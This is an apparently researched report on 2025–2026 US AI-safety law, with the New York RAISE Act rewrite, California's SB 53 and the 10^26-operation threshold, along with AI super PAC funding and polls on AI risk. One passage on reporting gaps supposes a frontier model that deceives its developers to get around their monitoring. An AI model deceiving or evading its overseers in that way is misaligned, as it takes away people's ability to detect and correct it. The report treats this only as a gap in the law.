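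The agreed amendments are in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repealed and replaced the whole June text. Hochul signed them on March 27, 2026. The table compares the two versions. Distillation, in the first row, means using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

| | As passed, June 2025 | As signed, with the agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute, plus distilled models that cost over $5 million | More than 10^26 operations |
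| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training compute | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Dangerous models | Ban on release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but a transparency report on release |
| Size of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
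| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives the reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The signed law goes further than California's SB 53 in several ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it has happened, while SB 53 allows 15 days. They must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, while SB 53 requires them only to describe their approach. The new office can write rules, charges large developers for its running costs, and requires private companies to name anyone who owns 5% or more of them.

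Hochul's rewrite kept the 72-hour reporting deadline but applied it to fewer events. Under the June text, a developer would have had to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under the signed law, a theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer does not have to report one that injures nobody. SB 53 doesn't require a report in that case either, though SB 1047 would have.

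The switch to a revenue threshold also exempts low-revenue developers from civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers. City & State noted that some developers raise billions from investors while earning little, and that Chinese AI companies tend to have lower revenue. Such companies must still publish basic transparency reports and report incidents if their models are above 10^26 operations. The fines for large developers are small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of that revenue, and it is a far smaller share for the leading developers.

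Gounardes nevertheless called it "the strongest law in the country", and Bores argued that it had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". They warned in their joint press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), that the chance to address severe risks might not last, and said that tech lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill. The sponsors had an interest in presenting the result as a victory over powerful opponents. The law was somewhat stronger than California's, as they said, but much weaker than the bill they had passed in June.

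Leading the Future had objected to the June version as part of a patchwork of state laws. That objection is much weaker against the signed law, because a company can satisfy both New York and California by reporting incidents within 72 hours and writing one detailed framework. The New York industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support, although OpenAI still preferred a single federal standard. A patchwork could still develop if other states adopted different definitions or contradictory rules.

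The law takes effect in January 2027, so no developer had to comply with it during the 2026 campaigns. Bores could cite its passage as an achievement, but neither he nor his opponents could cite any effect on safety or innovation.

### Whether 10^26 operations still marks the frontier

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This is a serious problem for both laws. SB 53's findings describe a need to track "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems", and some of those systems now fall below its threshold.

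A company that has trained, or started to train, one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, even if its other models are efficient enough to fall below it. If its revenue is high enough, it must also have a framework. But the framework, transparency reports and incident reports only have to cover models above the threshold. If such a company releases a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train and outperforms every other model on the market, it does not have to publish a transparency report for that model. It also does not have to tell either state if the model deceives its developers to get around their monitoring. California's law encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but does not require it.

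Anthropic's figures may not match the legal count exactly. Both laws include computing used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other later changes, so a model near the threshold could fall on either side of it. Other companies may use more computing than Anthropic does. Still, most of one leading developer's new models fall below the threshold, which makes it a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

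The stricter bills might have worked a little better. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the compute threshold every year, beginning by January 2027. But the bill also covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency could not have removed that condition. At $1 per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, so at that price or below, any model trained with fewer operations would have been exempt even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold. At half that price, a model could have used almost 2 × 10^26 operations and still been exempt.

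RAISE as passed had the same cost requirement, but its distillation clause would also have applied to a smaller model trained using a covered one, if the smaller model's computing cost more than $5 million. If the efficient models of 2026 were made this way, Hochul's rewrite removed the provision that would have covered them.

Another option is to regulate models by what they can do. An early version of SB 1047 also covered models that a developer could reasonably expect to match those above the threshold, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*. But while a company can calculate its computing before training, it often cannot tell what the model will be able to do until afterwards. SB 53 accounts for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to favour definitions that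 are simple, that outsiders can check, and that companies can apply before training.

The department can only recommend a change, which the legislature would have to pass. New York's new office can add reporting requirements and suggest amendments in its annual reports, which begin in 2028, but the law does not expressly let it change the 10^26 figure. Newsom's warning about a false sense of security seems more justified now than it did in 2024, although he was thinking of smaller, specialised models, and he accepted the same figure when he signed SB 53.

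### A Republican's bill in Utah

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed an AI transparency bill in 2026. The White House pressured him to drop it, as part of a wider effort against state regulation of AI. He publicly defied the administration for months and campaigned against AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. After winning his race for the state Senate in June, he said he would keep working on AI there.

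Fiefia's case shows that support for these laws did not come only from Democrats in states with large technology industries. It also suggests that the Trump administration opposed even relatively mild regulation, such as a transparency bill, and not just strict liability bills like SB 1047. Fiefia took a different kind of risk from Bores or Wiener, because a Democrat who resists a Republican White House usually pleases Democratic primary voters, while a Republican who does so may lose donors, endorsements and colleagues' support. His defiance is fairly strong evidence that he cared about the issue, though attacks on wealthy tech donors may also have been popular with his voters.

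### How to read a legislator's record

Candidates can present almost any connection with a bill as leadership, so a more useful measure is how much work they did or political risk they took. The lead author usually does the most work and takes the most risk, because that person has to negotiate the text, find the votes and answer for the result. Wiener was a lead author twice in California. Bores was one in the New York Assembly, and by November 2025 Leading the Future had announced that it would target him for it.

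Co-sponsors usually just add their names to a bill. New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* lists Lasher first among RAISE's 17 co-sponsors at that point, and Plural Policy's *A 6453* (2025) later counted 48 sponsors, nearly a third of the 150-member chamber. His place at the top of the list suggests he joined early, before the bill was easy to support, but does not show whether he helped write it or persuaded anyone else to vote for it. But he had entered the Assembly only that January, which left him little time to lead on anything.

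A floor vote is useful only if one checks which text was being voted on. California's Senate first passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, but the Assembly then amended it to add the transparency law. When the bill came back in September 2025, the Senate approved it by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). A senator who voted yes the first time and no the second could truthfully claim to have voted for SB 53, despite opposing the version that became law. New York's lawmakers likewise voted on the strict RAISE Act in June 2025 and on its milder replacement in early 2026. Neither vote would help a voter much in choosing between Bores and Lasher, who had both put their names to the original bill.

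Amendments are harder to judge because they should be compared with what the sponsors could realistically have got, which outsiders can only estimate. Bores and Gounardes accepted the loss of the release ban and a 90% cut in the maximum penalties, but Hochul could have vetoed the bill, as Newsom had done with SB 1047, and the final deal was stronger than her opening offer. It is also unclear how much of that improvement was due to Bores personally, since City & State credited legislative leaders with strengthening the deal. Wiener's record is similarly ambiguous. He settled for much less in SB 53 than he had wanted from SB 1047 in 2024, but SB 53 is in force.

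How a legislator responded to lobbying is probably the best guide to how he would behave in Congress, but it is also the hardest part of his record to observe. The successive texts of RAISE show what the sponsors gave up between March and June 2025, but not whether lobbyists, colleagues or the governor's staff persuaded them. The press release about "ferocious opposition" is the sponsors' own account. The timing of the final negotiations is better evidence, because Leading the Future had already announced its campaign against Bores when he and his colleagues held out for more than Hochul's copy of California's law. But he was running for Congress by then, and a visible win on AI would help him with voters and donors who cared about the subject.

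Lasher, one of dozens of co-sponsors, did not face a comparable test. Lobbyists who want to weaken a bill have much more reason to press its author, so Lasher's record gives little indication of how he would respond to that pressure. Axios reported that he also supported a moratorium on building data centres, but this campaign position does not show what he would give up to get one.

Bores had shown that he would make AI safety a priority and could get a bill through a legislature against organised opposition, while Lasher had shown that he agreed with the bill. Someone who wanted a member of Congress to write AI laws therefore had good reason to prefer Bores, but someone who only wanted a reliable vote for them had much less.

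## The two donor coalitions that formed in 2025 and 2026

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with a promise to oppose politicians who held the AI industry back. Public First followed late that year to support politicians who wanted safeguards. The two networks have much the same structure: a main super PAC, a super PAC for each party, and a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. The public can find out much more about who funded Leading the Future's super PACs, because its donors mostly gave to them directly, while Public First's super PACs got most of their money from its nonprofit.

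### Leading the Future

Two political consultants lead the network. Josh Vlasto used to work for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and is also a spokesman for the crypto super PAC Fairshake. Zac Moffatt was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign and runs the conservative consulting firm Targeted Victory. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* that they planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. In their press release, they promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", along with "those who support that agenda", so the network planned from the start to oppose politicians as well as bills.

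Leading the Future's backers had just lost a fight in Congress. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill after members of both parties objected. Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, held talks before the launch, according to The Washington Times' *Leading the Future*, a topic page that reprints Wikipedia's summary.

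Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its first filing with the FEC, shows $50.1 million in contributions from August to December 2025. Andreessen Horowitz's management company gave $25 million, Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each, and the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. In February 2026 the venture firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave another $25 million. The party arms received smaller gifts. The investor Ron Conway gave Think Big $500,000, and a company belonging to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, gave American Mission $250,000. These gifts total about $75.9 million, and Andreessen Horowitz, its founders and the Brockmans gave 99% of it.

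The main committee passes money to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones, and buys no ads itself. Each had received $20 million by the end of June 2026. A third arm, Building the Future, started advertising in mid-October for candidates who support data centres. Build American AI, an affiliated 501(c)(4), runs issue campaigns and organises supporters against stricter regulation. The main committee gave it $500,000 in October 2025, and the public does not know who else has given.

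The network was more selective in its attacks than the press release suggested. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in Molly White's campaign-finance tracker, shows $37.6 million of independent expenditures across 50 races. Of that, $29.4 million supported candidates of both parties. The other $8.2 million opposed Democrats, and almost all of it was spent against Alex Bores. The network therefore spent almost nothing attacking Scott Wiener over his two California bills. It did not punish every author of a state AI law, though one expensive attack may be enough if the aim is to frighten other legislators.

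### Public First

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First. danieleth quotes their launch release, in which Stewart called for "meaningful oversight of the most powerful technology ever created" and Carson spoke of "guarding against risks to our children, jobs, national security, and humanity". Carson listed catastrophic risk to humanity last, after worries that voters already had.

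Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, the committee for Democratic races, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, the committee for Republican ones, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The third committee, also named Public First, is bipartisan. The nonprofit Public First Action oversees all three. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), it chose candidates using a questionnaire about transparency, children, jobs, national security, whistleblowers, and the division of power between Congress and the states. Carson planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, according to a news report reprinted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Citation Needed counted 14 races in which the super PACs spent money.

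Public First Action's first ad supported two bills by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. One was about children's safety online, and the other would write into law Trump's call for a national AI framework, which he had made in an executive order aimed at state AI laws. Public First opposes preemption of state laws only when it comes without strong federal safeguards, so it can support a national framework that includes them.

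Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on February 12, 2026. Anthropic (2026) argued that companies were adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, that no federal framework was expected soon, and that "vast resources" had gone to organisations opposing regulation. It listed four priorities: transparency from frontier developers, a federal framework that doesn't override state laws with weaker rules, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks.

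Anthropic gave a second $20 million on July 21. By then it wanted more than transparency. In its July announcement, it called for mandatory testing and independent evaluation of the riskiest models, and for governments to have some way of slowing or blocking a dangerous release (Anthropic, 2026). These proposals are close to the provisions of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed.

The July announcement also stated that neither gift could go toward influencing any candidate's election, a condition the February announcement had not mentioned. Public First Action can easily comply. It had raised more than $80 million by June 30, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only $20 million of that came from Anthropic. By the end of September it had sent about $23 million to its two party arms, far less than the $60 million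 it had from other donors.

Even with this condition, Anthropic's money can help the campaigns. Suppose a nonprofit has $60 million from other donors and plans to spend $20 million of it on public education, leaving $40 million for super PACs. If Anthropic pays for the education instead, the nonprofit can give the whole $60 million to super PACs without spending any of Anthropic's money on ads. The gift also helps with the tax rules, because a 501(c)(4) can safely spend more on elections when it spends more on education. If Public First Action would not otherwise have paid for the education Anthropic funded, the gift freed up no money, though it still helped with the tax limit.

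### Companies, executives and employees

OpenAI and Anthropic have different ties to the two networks, though news reports often describe the contest as a fight between the companies. OpenAI is not among the donors in Leading the Future's first filing. The filing lists the Brockmans' gifts as personal contributions and OpenAI as Greg Brockman's employer.

*OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that the Brockmans had promised $50 million in total. Around the end of September 2026, Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give the second half and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to show how staff pressured him. In October, OpenAI's chief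 executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

OpenAI's president and his wife supplied a third of the network's disclosed money, and another senior executive took part in early talks, but the filings don't show that OpenAI itself funded the network. By contrast, Andreessen Horowitz's first $25 million came from the firm. The filing then attributed half to each founder, so reports that the two men "personally" gave the money are only technically right.

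Anthropic gave to the nonprofit, while its employees gave to the super PACs. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Public First super PAC $1 million in May 2026, as *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported after the July filings. Five other employees gave almost $2.2 million in June, nearly all of it between June 8 and June 11, shortly before the New York primary. Peter Lofgren, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, made the largest of those gifts, $999,900. Anthropic's ban on election spending does not apply to any of these gifts. Citation Needed lists them under "Anthropic PBC", so a hurried reader could mistake them for a corporate donation.

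People at rival companies gave too, though much less. Staff at Google DeepMind gave $250,000 to Public First's super PAC, and Todor Markov of Meta Superintelligence Labs gave $50,000 to each of the party arms. Tech workers also backed a new super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, which had nearly $400,000 at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

Meta, which develops its own AI models, stayed outside both networks and put tens of millions of dollars into super PACs for state elections. These include Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California and the American Technology Excellence Project, which works in other states. Both support state candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Leading the Future also spent on state races and sent $3 million to a Florida committee in early 2026. By August, super PACs on both sides were putting money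 into state elections (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

### Why the published totals disagree

In January 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. NOTUS compared this with the FEC filing, which showed $50.3 million, including interest. Public First's figures have a similar gap. The table lists the main totals by date. Three of them are the networks' own claims, which outsiders cannot check. The figures from Citation Needed and Transformer, a publication about AI policy, come from federal filings.

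| Date | Network | What the figure measures | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | Leading the Future | Raised, by its own account | $125 million | NOTUS |
| December 31, 2025 | Leading the Future | Received by the main super PAC | $50.3 million | Leading the Future |
| April 2026 | Leading the Future | Raised, by its own account | Over $140 million | Axios |
| June 30, 2026 | Public First | Raised by the nonprofit, by its own account | Over $80 million | Axios |
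| September 30, 2026 | Public First | Received by the two party arms | $29.2 million | Transformer |
| Late 2026, undated | Leading the Future | Independent expenditures | $37.6 million | Citation Needed |
| Late 2026, undated | Public First | Independent expenditures | $23.3 million | Citation Needed |
| December 1, 2026 | Public First | Independent expenditures | $26.4 million | Transformer |

Leading the Future's own total includes its nonprofit, which explains some of the gap. The total probably also included pledges. Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) shows that the main super PAC took in $25.2 million from January to March 2026, but the network's announced total rose by only about $15 million between January and April. The simplest explanation is that the network had already counted some of that money in January. If it had also counted the Brockmans' second $25 million, part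 of the $140 million never arrived.

Double counting probably explains a smaller discrepancy. Citation Needed's page lists $80.8 million raised by Leading the Future's committees, $5 million more than the total of the outside gifts. The extra $5 million is in Think Big's receipts and matches one of the main committee's transfers.

Trackers also include different committees and update at different times. In June, Fortune (2026) cited Transformer's count of more than $50 million in spending by AI-related super PACs, with nearly $28 million from the pro-safety side and $22 million from the other. Several weeks later, WYSU published a lower OpenSecrets total of $43.3 million. Cumulative spending cannot fall, so the two totals must have covered different things. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, its tracker follows a chosen set of committees in federal elections, which leaves out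 Meta's spending on state races.

The two late totals for Public First differ by about $3 million. More than half of the difference is in spending to support Bores, which Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists as $15.0 million and Citation Needed lists as $13.2 million. Transformer also includes $599,445 spent against Gabe Evans, a Republican, which is missing from Citation Needed's totals, so Citation Needed's page may be older.

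The spending figures in the table would not include ads by Build American AI or Public First Action that praise or criticise a candidate's record on AI but avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". A nonprofit that runs such ads only has to report its total fundraising to the IRS once a year, according to NOTUS, so trackers cannot count this spending.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reached a much larger total by including gifts to nonprofits. The group, which wants tighter campaign-finance laws, counted more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and nonprofits before the 2026 election. AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Some of the difference went to education, lobbying, staff and state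 elections, and some was unspent. Leading the Future alone ended the cycle with just over $20 million.

### What the two sides say about each other

Critics accuse Leading the Future of trying to buy freedom from regulation. Bores told NOTUS that its backers "want unbridled control" over work, schools, utility bills and the climate. Carson described his project as countering "anti-regulatory voices". Vlasto and Moffatt reply that they want one national set of rules that would create jobs, protect users and families, and keep America ahead of China.

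The moratorium is the best evidence against that reply. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years without setting a federal standard instead. Their support shows that two of the organisations closest to the network were willing to accept a long period with very few rules. It does not prove they would oppose every federal law, and OpenAI later expressed support for the rewritten RAISE Act. Leading the Future could answer the charge by publishing a federal bill with binding safety duties and backing candidates who promised to vote for it.

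Opponents of Public First accuse it of serving Anthropic's business. David Sacks, the White House adviser, made a similar charge against Anthropic, accusing it of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states", 404 Media reported. Anthropic replies that good regulation means more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, so that smaller competitors are not held back.

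The reply is fairly convincing on transparency laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their main duties on large companies, so they do little to keep start-ups out of the market. They also added little burden for Anthropic, because the major developers already published safety frameworks. Anthropic's call for governments to be able to block releases is harder to explain as self-interest, since its own models could be blocked. The charge of self-interest is more plausible for its support of chip export controls and curbs on distillation by competitors, which would directly hurt Chinese rivals. Anthropic may sincerely believe these policies make the world safer, but they would be good for its business either way.

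Anthropic's employees probably own shares in the company, so their donations could reflect conviction, self-interest or both. Gifts to Public First from employees of Google DeepMind or Meta are a small part of the total, but they are better evidence of conviction because those donors have no obvious financial reason to help Anthropic.

Leading the Future's side also portrays Public First as a vehicle for the effective altruism movement, which supported Carrick Flynn in 2022. There is surely some overlap, because many people in that movement care about AI risk, but outsiders can't tell how much of the money comes from them. Public First Action supplied about 80% of what the two party arms had received by the end of September, according to Transformer's tracker and its *Defending Our Values PAC*. The nonprofit's only large disclosed donor is Anthropic, which gave on the condition that its money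 not pay for campaigns. If Public First Action kept to that condition, the public does not know the original source of most of the money behind those ads.

Public First Action's donors can stay anonymous, which is awkward for a group whose first demand of AI companies is transparency. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* makes that criticism and points out that, when it appeared, Public First Action was the only nonprofit in either network that was sending money to super PACs. Donors may have good reasons for staying anonymous, such as an employer on the other side or fear of the White House, but their anonymity leaves Public First unable to disprove what its opponents say about them.

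Leading the Future routed more than $30 million of its spending through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment, and the FEC had no quorum to act on a complaint.

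Campaign Legal Center rejects both sides' accounts and treats the two networks as parts of one industry operation that drowns out ordinary voters, most of whom have no comparable way to influence AI policy. Very few people did supply the money, but the networks disagree about preemption. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that they spent $50.7 million in primaries, including $21.3 million on opposite sides of the Bores race, where voters heard a great deal from both.

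### An AI super PAC's ad for Chris Gober

In early 2026, American Mission spent about $372,000 airing a television ad for Chris Gober, an Austin lawyer in a Republican House primary, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober had been the chief lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC, and he promised on his website to "champion smart investments in American AI infrastructure". The ad presented him as a conservative ally of Trump and did not mention AI.

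A television ad has perhaps 30 seconds to win votes, and few Republican primary voters were choosing a candidate based on his views on AI infrastructure. Raising the subject could even have lost Gober support. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. American Mission's donors wanted a friendly member of Congress, and an ad about Trump was a better way to get one. Gober could easily find out who had paid for the ad and what they cared about, even if most viewers never did.

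Public First had less reason than Leading the Future to worry that talking about AI would lose votes, because its position is popular. In February, Anthropic cited a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Some of the network's ads, such as the one about Blackburn's bills, did deal with technology. But Public First's strategists also had reason to talk about something else, because AI might not win many votes. A voter can agree with a candidate about AI and still choose on immigration or the cost of living.

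AI can become an issue in a race even when the ads don't mention it. Carson predicted in January that Leading the Future would find AI harder than crypto, because everyone has a view on AI and the public would not stay complacent. An opponent can also tell voters who paid for the ads. In South Carolina's Senate race that autumn, the Democrat Annie Andrews did much the same when she called Darline Graham "Data Center Darline". Two of the network's super PACs supported Graham with about $5 million.

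## What voters think about AI risk

In polls throughout 2025 and 2026, most Americans wanted stricter rules for AI, under almost every wording of the question. But few chose AI when asked which problems they most wanted the government to deal with. Public First could therefore expect voters to agree with its candidates about AI, but had much less reason to expect the issue to decide their votes.

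### Concern and support for regulation

The Quinnipiac University Poll phoned a random sample of 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23, 2026, for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found that 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI. When asked whether "the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI", 74% said it was not and 13% said it was.

At about the same time, the polling firm SSRS asked 1,330 adult citizens a similar question for the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, but added a middle option. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26% said "about the right amount" and 8% said "too much".

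Polls in the autumn had similar results. Two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, but its figure is close to the universities'. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC from September 24 to 28, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.

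The table breaks these answers down by party. The summer figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), for which SSRS interviewed 1,320 citizens.

| Answer | Poll, 2026 | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 65% | 77% | 72% | 53% |
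| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 68% | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 74% | 88% | 80% | 59% |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October | 66% | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow, September | 64% | 76% | not given | 54% |
| Oppose an AI data centre in their community | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 65% | 78% | 66% | 56% |
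| Oppose new data centres in their area | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 61% | 69% | 53% | 54% |

Republicans are less worried about AI than Democrats, but most still want more regulation of it. A Republican candidate who supports AI rules therefore agrees with most of his party's voters, even if he has to defy the White House, as Doug Fiefia did in Utah.

The figures for independents are less reliable. Annenberg counts people who lean toward a party as members of it, which left only 115 independents in the spring (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *AI Topline*, 2026). With so few people, sampling error alone can move the result by eight points or more in either direction, so the fall from 72% to 61% may not reflect a real change in opinion.

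Neither party had a clear advantage on AI. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Voters of both parties want rules on AI, but they don't trust the same politicians to write them. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Donald Trump in eight policy areas, Democrats and Republicans differed by 65 points on AI regulation, the smallest gap of the eight.

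Both donor networks can find some support in polls on preemption. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to lead on regulating AI, 15% preferred the states and 33% were unsure. Leading the Future could cite this as support for one national standard. But people who want the federal government to lead may still object if Congress cancels state laws without replacing them, and Annenberg's question did not cover that case.

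### What changed and what did not

Pollsters often ask slightly different questions, so comparing their results can suggest a change in opinion that didn't happen. The only safe way to track opinion over time is to compare the same pollster's results on an identical question.

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan group funded mainly by the Pew Charitable Trusts, surveyed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the 2021 question described AI differently, as computer programs that learn human tasks such as recognising speech, according to a footnote in the full results (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew first used the current wording in December 2022.

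The next table lists questions that pollsters repeated with the same wording.

| Answer | Pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center | 38% (December 2022), 52% (summer 2023) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | Pew Research Center | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
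| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University Poll | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| AI is one of the top five priorities | Navigator Research | 7% (December 2025) | 21% (October 2026) |

In Pew's surveys, concern about AI jumped in the months after ChatGPT's release and then stayed almost level for three years, except among adults under 30. The share of them who were more concerned than excited rose from 29% in December 2022 to 55% by June 2026.

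Scott Rasmussen's Napolitan News Service, which asks registered voters whether programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America, did not find a steady decline in opinion either. Its *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) shows voters almost evenly divided in June 2023, at 35% "good" to 34% "bad". By July 2025 "good" led by 20 points, and in March 2026 the two were level at 39%. The three polls are too far apart to show when opinion turned.

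Support for regulation was already high in early 2025 and rose only a little. The two largest changes in the table since the start of 2025 are the rise in opposition to local data centres, by 12 points in about four months, and the tripling in ten months of the share of people who made AI a priority. In 2026, the priority voters gave AI changed much more than their views on whether to regulate it.

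### Belief in catastrophic risk

In September, after public warnings about rogue AI agents, the Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed Americans about AI again. Its *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. In a poll reported by The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

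These numbers would have surprised most AI safety researchers a few years earlier, but the question asked only what AI "could potentially" do, and a person could reasonably be very concerned whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. The figures also don't show how long the concern will last. The September polls followed weeks of alarming news, and Quinnipiac's March poll did not include the same question.

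*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) claims more in its title than its evidence supports. The article is about a Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity. Many people accept that a nuclear war could kill them but aren't terrified from day to day.

Questions about what to do are more informative because people have to choose. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, the most popular was slowing down, with 47%, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

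Democrats take AI's risks more seriously than Republicans do. In an Economist/YouGov poll from September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). "AI's risks" could include job losses and scams as well as extinction, so the poll doesn't show that Democrats are more worried about extinction.

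### Data centres

In March 2026, Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre near their homes, while 53% opposed a nearby nuclear plant, according to The Decoder's *Americans would rather live next to a nuclear plant* (2026). Quinnipiac's figure that month was 65%, and Annenberg's was 49%. The polls were taken within a few weeks of each other, so their methods must explain most of the difference. Annenberg offered a neutral answer, which 30% chose, and asked about "data centers" without mentioning AI, while Quinnipiac asked about "an AI data center".

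Annenberg's results suggest that opposition to data centres is fairly separate from fear of AI. Between spring and summer, that opposition rose sharply, but views on regulation and on AI's effect on the country showed no statistically significant change. In the summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. The two groups barely differed on local data centres, which 64% of the non-users and 60% of the heaviest users opposed.

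Practical concerns probably explain much of the opposition. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72% of opponents cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. But the interviewers read out only those three reasons, so the poll doesn't show how many opponents mainly feared AI itself.

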